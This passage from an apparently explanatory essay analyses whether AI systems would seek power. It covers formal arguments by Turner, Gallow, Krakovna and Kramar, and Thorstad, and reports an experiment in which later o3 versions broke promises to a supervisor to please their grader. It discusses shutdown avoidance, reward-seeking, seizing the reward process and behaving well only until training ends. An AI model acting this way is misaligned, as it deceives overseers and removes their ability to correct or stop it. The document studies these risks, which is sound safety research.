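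The strict counting argument infers a frequency from a measure, and Belrose and Pope are right that this inference is unreliable. Carlsmith's looser version is about what to believe when the frequency is unknown, so their parallel is a weaker objection to it. But his 25% is a judgement based on many considerations and doesn't follow from the count. The failure of the strict argument doesn't support a figure as low as 0.1% either, unless there is separate evidence that training favours other goals.

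Turner has moved closer to the critics' view. In 2022 he argued that reward shapes a model's behaviour during training without necessarily becoming what the model wants. This limits what his theorems about optimal policies imply for trained systems, because in those theorems the reward function is the agent's goal. In later comments on LessWrong, he said he still endorsed his paper with Tadepalli but sometimes fantasised about retracting *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. He also objected to a talk that cited his results to show that most reward functions encourage power-seeking, because he hadn't shown this for real trained systems. So on his present view, a forecast needs evidence about what training does to a model.

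### Evidence about what training produces

Some of that evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models try to get high scores from the automated process that grades their outputs. This is hard to observe directly, because a model that seeks high scores behaves like one that pursues its developers' goals whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

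Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed by training two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Each copy then worked on a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The researchers used documents because a capable model might recognise that it was being tested if the prompt stated the preferences.

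They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap is more informative than the separate rates because both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises than before, probably by drawing attention to honesty in general.

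Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in 14 coding evaluations of style choices, such as whether to use double quotes. Later versions of o3 sided more with the grader against users or developers. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little over the run. The researchers also tested copies of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that had learned to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted those copies' behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

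These results are a problem for anyone who expects training to produce roughly the goals that developers intended, but they don't show how common the effect is among AI systems in general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Different training may have produced different goals, but one attempted replication can't rule out other explanations.

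The experiment also can't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. Suppose an observer starts with equal confidence in three possibilities for the late version of o3: it wants what its developers want, wants approval for its own sake, or wants approval as a means. If the results are eight times as likely under either of the last two as under the first, the first possibility falls from 33% to about 6%, and the other two rise to 47% each.

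The two that remain have very different implications for power. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward on its current episode, the task it is working on now. Such a system may have little use for lasting power, like the AI that only wants to deliver the milk. But Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeker might try to seize control of the reward process. A system that wants approval as a means could have almost any further goal, so the observer knows little more about that goal than before. Redwood Research adds that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least comparably plausible.

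### Predicting which traits will spread

Other researchers are trying to work out in advance which traits training will make more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the frequency of genes. In its simplest form, where a trait passes unchanged from one round to the next, the change in the trait's share is

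Δp = Cov(w, t) / w̄,

where t is 1 for outputs with the trait and 0 for the others, w is an output's score, and w̄ is the average score. Suppose half of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader. Those answers score 0.7 on average, and the rest score 0.5. The covariance is 0.05 and the average score is 0.6, so if the next round reproduces answers in proportion to their scores, the share rises from 50% to about 58%. The trait spreads even though the scoring never mentions it.

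In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures the pressures making a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They checked it on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical toy model, in which reward-seeking can come to dominate from a very low starting probability if training is diverse enough.

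A cruder calculation shows why varied training environments could matter so much. Suppose a habit that works in only one environment starts out 1,000 times as common as reasoning about the grader, which works in all of them. Each round of training doubles the relative weight of whatever works. After 20 rounds in that one environment, both have doubled 20 times, so the habit is still 1,000 times as common. If the 20 rounds are instead spread across 20 environments, the habit doubles once and reasoning about the grader doubles 20 times, which makes it about 500 times as common as the habit.

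This work could eventually let an observer base the weights on how a system was trained instead of treating outcomes alike, but so far it narrows the distribution in only a few respects. It supports putting more weight on seeking reward after long and varied reinforcement learning. However, a trait such as reasoning about the grader is much less than a complete utility function, and the work doesn't establish how a system would rank being shut down against its other options.

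An AI may also have no single goal for the observer to be uncertain about. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as dependent on context, so a model can seek reward on coding tasks but not in ordinary chat. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misaligned behaviour of current systems as "still somewhat incoherent", although it increasingly looks like an effort to score well. A distribution over utility functions assigns each system one fixed ranking of outcomes. If a system's preferences change with how a task is presented, the observer needs probabilities for what it will do in each context, and those probabilities may not correspond to any distribution over goals.

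## Does power still serve most goals across plausible weightings?

Someone who can't choose between several weightings can still accept the conclusions that hold under every weighting they take seriously. For example, the judge who accepted any weight from 0.3 to 0.45 for the z-goal could rank A above B, because that ranking holds across the whole range. Choosing a set of weightings still takes judgement, but less than choosing a single one.

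Tarsney calls something a convergent goal only if the result holds for every distribution that meets his three conditions. He distinguishes three strengths of convergence. A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower one, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if the agent does so with probability 1. "More likely" can mean 51% under one weighting and 95% under another, so the direction of an effect can stay the same across weightings while its size varies.

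### Gallow's random desires

Gallow asks what his imagined superintelligence, Sia, would choose if her desires were a random sample from all possible desires. They assign a value to each whole world, a complete history that includes her own choices. His distribution has to meet three conditions:

- On average, we expect every world to satisfy her desires to the same degree, which he calls μ.
- For each world, a value at least some distance above μ is exactly as likely as a value at least that far below it.
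- Learning how well some worlds satisfy her desires tells us nothing about the others.

It follows that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. Reflecting each value in a set of desires around μ turns a world worth 3 more than μ into one worth 3 less. The reflected desires are as likely as the originals, and they reverse Sia's preference between the two acts. If she can only accept shutdown or copy herself to another server, and each act has fixed consequences, she is as likely to prefer shutdown as copying herself.

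With three or more acts, the odds of coming first can differ even though every pair is evenly matched. Gallow shows this under a stronger assumption, that the values of all worlds follow the same normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Across the possible desires, an act's expected utility then has a standard deviation of

σ · √(Σ P(W)²),

where P(W) is the probability that the act leads to world W. An act with one certain result has a standard deviation of σ. For an act with four equally likely results it is σ/2, because high and low values partly cancel out. The act with the wider spread is more often the best and more often the worst. If Sia has two certain acts and one with four equally likely results, she chooses each certain act about 36% of the time and the uncertain one 28%. She is therefore biased towards acts that leave less to chance.

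Gallow also proves a minimum that doesn't depend on the normal distribution. If Sia has n acts to choose from, and no world can result from more than one of them, she chooses each act with a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1). This minimum is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four, but only about 0.2% for ten, so it rules out very little when there are many acts.

He doubts that a dislike of chance would lead Sia towards power. Improving her own intelligence would make her later choices harder to predict, and a plan to eliminate humanity would depend on how people responded.

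A more promising bias appears when Sia makes several choices in a row. Suppose she can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes and their values come independently from the same distribution, today's is the best only one time in ten, so she waits 90% of the time. She is also biased towards keeping her desires, because she can then choose between a and b later, whereas changing them would commit her to a. When the three resulting worlds have independent values from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two thirds of the time.

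A bias towards further choices can lead an agent to risk death. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Suppose she can play at most twice, settles on a complete plan at the start, and has normally distributed desires. She then plays the first round about 64% of the time, because two of the three plans start with playing. The result seems perverse because the conditions give worlds where Sia dies the same expected value as worlds where she lives, so the risk of death doesn't count against playing.

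Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources. Thorstad draws the lesson that we can't show that AI agents will seek power in any problematic sense without more substantial assumptions about what they are like.

### Why the theorem about rearranged rewards gives a different answer

Turner and colleagues find a two-to-one majority for running over being off, whereas Gallow finds even odds between any two acts. These results are compatible because Gallow's even odds apply to acts with fixed consequences and to complete plans. The plan "run and do x" is as likely to lose to "be off" as to beat it. But a machine that runs can then do whichever of x and y it prefers, so running gives it the better of two values, while being off gives it only one, and running is better two thirds of the time. Sia waits for later prizes for the same reason.

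The two models also differ in what goals are about. In the model used by Turner and colleagues, different plans can pass through the same states and collect the same rewards there. In Gallow's, each world records what Sia chose, so two acts never share a consequence. He prefers this because a real agent might care how it gets a result. An agent that loves calculating π may not want to stop to gather resources, even if doing so would eventually bring more digits. But this also makes the advantage of options depend entirely on how many histories follow each move, and those numbers can be equal, as in the example with red and blue buttons.

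A commenter on an online draft of Gallow's paper pointed out that, given even odds between any two complete plans, nearly all of the best plans could still have the same first step, such as "improve your technology". This is right, and it limits what we can infer about power from the even odds. Gallow had already said in the exchange that two biases oppose each other, since more plans may follow a step towards power but those plans may also leave more to chance. He didn't know which bias would be stronger in the commenter's example.

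### When similar worlds have similar values

Other commenters objected to Gallow's third condition, independence. If two worlds differ only in the position of one teaspoon, an agent that likes the first will almost certainly like the second. Independence rules this out, along with nearly every goal that anyone could put into words. A paperclip maximiser, for example, gives the same value to all worlds with the same number of paperclips.

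Gallow answered a more general challenge by saying that he had chosen the most natural distribution he could think of, to be charitable to the instrumental convergence thesis, and that anyone who objects should say which distribution would make the thesis true. That is a fair demand of people who say "most goals" without giving a weighting, but it doesn't make independence a neutral assumption.

The objection affects some of his results much more than others. His result of even odds between two fixed acts relies only on the reflection argument. That argument still works if similar worlds have similar values, as long as reflecting all the values together leaves the probabilities unchanged.

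The minimum of 1/2^(n−1) doesn't hold across all plausible weightings. Suppose Sia can go to Crete, go to Norway, or let a coin decide between them. In Gallow's model, Crete after a coin toss is a separate world with an independent value. With normally distributed values, Sia chooses the coin about 30% of the time. But if each destination is worth nearly the same to her however she gets there, she will almost never choose the coin, because its value is close to the average of the other two.

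Power can also regain its advantage when similar outcomes have similar values. Suppose one thermostat offers 19, 20 or 21 degrees and another offers 10, 20 or 30. If all six results have independent values from the same distribution, an agent is equally likely to prefer either thermostat. Now suppose the agent can't feel a difference of one degree and doesn't care which thermostat it uses, while the values of 10, 20 and 30 degrees remain independent. The second thermostat is then never worse than the first and is better two thirds of the time. The commenter who wrote about improving technology had a similar case in mind, where better tools allow larger changes to the world without increasing the number of available actions.

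So a realistic weighting could support more instrumental convergence than Gallow finds, or less, as in Thorstad's Dreamland, where a large set of options counts for little because the options are so alike.

### Agents that don't optimise

The theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* cover only agents that always find the best plan. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli dropped that assumption and argued that what matters is whether a decision procedure is retargetable. Every procedure has some setting, such as a utility function. It is retargetable from a small set of outcomes to a larger one if, whenever a setting makes the agent favour the small set, rearranging that setting makes the agent favour the larger one.

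Any procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes qualifies when the larger set contains copies of the smaller one. In the Pac-Man example with six goals, an agent might accept any outcome worth at least 5 and pick at random among those. Under two of the goals, death is the only unacceptable outcome, so the agent always survives. Under the other four, it survives half the time. Overall, it survives two thirds of the time, as often as an agent that always picks the best outcome or one that always picks the worst.

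Choosing outcomes badly is different from acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random. An agent has to be competent enough to reach distant outcomes before a change of goal can redirect it to them. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, can't get out of the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of reward will get it to the other rooms. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that searches the game much more thoroughly, probably can be redirected.

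Turner and Tadepalli speculated from this that better training methods would be more retargetable, and that sufficiently capable agents would tend to seek power for most settings of the reward function. They thought the agents of 2022 were harmless in this respect because they couldn't learn complicated enough sequences of actions, but that is no reason to expect later agents to be harmless. They also listed cases where their results give no cause for concern, including an AI that shares human interests and one whose choices aren't retargetable.

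Their theorem establishes the conclusion for different ways of making decisions, but not for different weightings of the settings, because it still counts every rearrangement equally. Thorstad expects many of his objections to the earlier theorem to apply to its successors too.

### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, narrowed the set of goals from all possible ones to those that training leaves open. Their training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. For example, suppose an agent learns the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin is always at the far end. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" both fit everything it did in training, and they lead to different behaviour only if the coin is moved.

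Suppose the trained agent reaches an unfamiliar state where it can shut down or carry on. Shutting down earns the shutdown state's reward once. Carrying on leads to other states, some of which the agent can revisit repeatedly. A goal that favours shutdown must give the shutdown state a higher reward than any of these revisitable states. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of one of them produces a goal that favours carrying on. The swap doesn't affect behaviour in training, because the agent never visited either state there. With n revisitable states, each goal that favours shutdown corresponds to n that favour carrying on, so among goals that favour one option over the other, at least n/(n + 1) avoid shutdown, which is 90% when n is nine.

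The proof requires the discounted visits to a state to add up to more than one. If a state is ten steps further away than shutdown and the agent can then stay there forever, the visits add up to about 3.5 at a discount rate of γ = 0.9, but only 0.5 at γ = 0.8. An impatient agent may therefore have few states that meet this requirement.

Krakovna and Kramar acknowledge that they simplify by assuming that the agent has learned a goal, that every goal in the set is equally likely, that rewards are never negative, and that the agent can't return to any state it saw in training.

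The theorem depends heavily on several of these assumptions. Ruling out negative rewards excludes goals that penalise every extra step, which is a natural way to write "finish as soon as possible". The theorem also doesn't cover the cleaning robots trained to finish and shut down, because being off was part of their training and the reward for it can no longer be swapped freely. Treating the remaining goals as equally likely is open to Thorstad's reply that learned values may carry over to unfamiliar choices. The theorem is still useful because it shows that good behaviour in training doesn't by itself exclude the goals people worry about.

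### What happens when the attempt can fail?

Most of these results compare positions that the agent can get just by choosing them. Tarsney thinks the most interesting question is how likely an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it worse off.

A small example shows how much the answer depends on the weighting. Suppose three outcomes have independent, uniform values. Success lets the agent pick its favourite, failure leaves it with x, and doing nothing leaves it with y. If the chance of success is q, the share of agents that try is

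1/2 + q/6,

or 58% when q is one half. Even when success is almost impossible, about half of them try, because a random goal is as likely to favour x over y as the reverse. But an AI that tried and failed to seize control could expect deletion or retraining, which most goals would count as a serious loss. If failure is the worst outcome under every goal, and the rest of the example stays the same, the share that try falls to q/2, or 25%. The first weighting treats all outcomes alike and the second doesn't, yet the second is much closer to what people usually mean by a costly failure.

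### Four kinds of goal

An agent with a short-lived goal benefits from power it already has, but it has little reason to acquire more. If fetching the milk takes an hour, extra power can save at most an hour, so preparation that takes an hour or more isn't worthwhile. Preparation that would halve the journey has to take less than 30 minutes. An agent with a long-term goal has more reason to acquire power because it keeps benefiting afterwards. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) therefore makes its argument about "broadly-scoped" goals. It adds that training could reinforce these goals, since an agent that expects supervisors to penalise bad behaviour has a reason to behave well until training ends.

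An easily satisfied agent wants power mainly as protection. It won't risk much to get more, including absolute power, while its prospects are good. But it may take large risks if it learns that its developers are about to replace it, because its prospects without power are then much worse.

Some agents may be averse to seizing control as such. If an attraction to seeking it is just as likely, as Tarsney supposes under complete ignorance, an agent could still be more likely than not to choose power, because it would refuse only if its aversion were stronger than the gain from power. For example, suppose power brings every agent a gain of 0.1, and their intrinsic attitudes to seeking it are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About 54% would choose power, compared with 84% if the gain were 1. An agent that refuses could still want savings or information that it can get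 without taking control from anyone.

When many outcomes have similar value under a goal, extra options help only if they differ in ways relevant to that goal. Suppose the values of two options follow the same normal distribution. If their correlation is 0.99, being able to choose between them adds a tenth as much value, on average, as it would if they were independent. A small drawback is then enough to make the second option not worth having.

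| Assumption about goals | Conclusion about power | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Any goal at all | A position that includes all of another's options is never worse | Losing even one option, or a cost of having more |
| Symmetric weighting of outcomes | A random agent is at least as likely to choose a position whose options contain a copy of the other's, made by swaps | Outcomes that deserve unequal weight, or a different list of outcomes |
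| Independent desires over whole worlds | Two fixed acts have even odds, but moves that allow more later choices do better | For the later choices, equally many histories after each move |
| Retargetable choices | Most rearrangements of a setting lead to the larger set of outcomes | Designers who favour the minority of settings |
| All goals that fit the training equally likely | Most avoid shutdown in an unfamiliar state | Learned values that carry over, or shutdown during training |
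| Short-lived | Power helps if it is quick to get | Preparation that takes longer than it saves |
| Easily satisfied | Power helps mainly as protection | A risk greater than the possible gain |
| Averse to seizing control | Power still helps if the agent can get it without seizing control | For seizing control, a gain larger than the aversion |
| Similar values for similar outcomes | Power helps if it extends reach in ways the goal is about | Extra options that differ only in other ways |

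### Useful, pursued, and pursued to a catastrophic degree

Thorstad distinguishes three claims. The first is that power would help with a wide range of goals, and the second is that a wide range of agents would pursue it. The third, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of agents would probably pursue things like power so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Most people sometimes pursue money, but hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because they expect to fail and partly because most people don't find the prospect appealing.

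Inclusion and near-absolute power support the first claim under any weighting, provided the agent already has the power and gives up nothing for it. The theorems about random and retargetable agents support a limited form of the second. They show that under certain weightings, an agent will more often than not take a step that keeps its options open if it gives up nothing by doing so. If the step does require giving something up, the answer depends on how the gains compare with the losses under each goal, which the symmetric weightings don't determine.

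None of these results establishes the third claim. Avoiding shutdown is different from seeking control over people. Thorstad points out that shutdown avoidance mostly bears on a later question in the argument, whether people could switch off an AI that was already trying to disempower them. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that very patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

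To get from the second claim to the third, someone has to show that the agent's gains would outweigh its concern for what it destroys. Thorstad describes two ways this could happen. The agent might give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or it might give it a reasonable weight but value its own project so highly that the achievable gains are still larger. Suppose an agent gives people's continued control a weight of 0.4, and taking over would improve its project by 0.3 on the same scale. It then has no reason to take over. But if the value of the project keeps growing with every extra planet it can use, any fixed weight on human control will eventually be too small. A slight misalignment, such as caring a little too much about whether people drink green tea, needn't have either effect.

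The gap between the claims isn't evidence of safety. Tarsney says that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.
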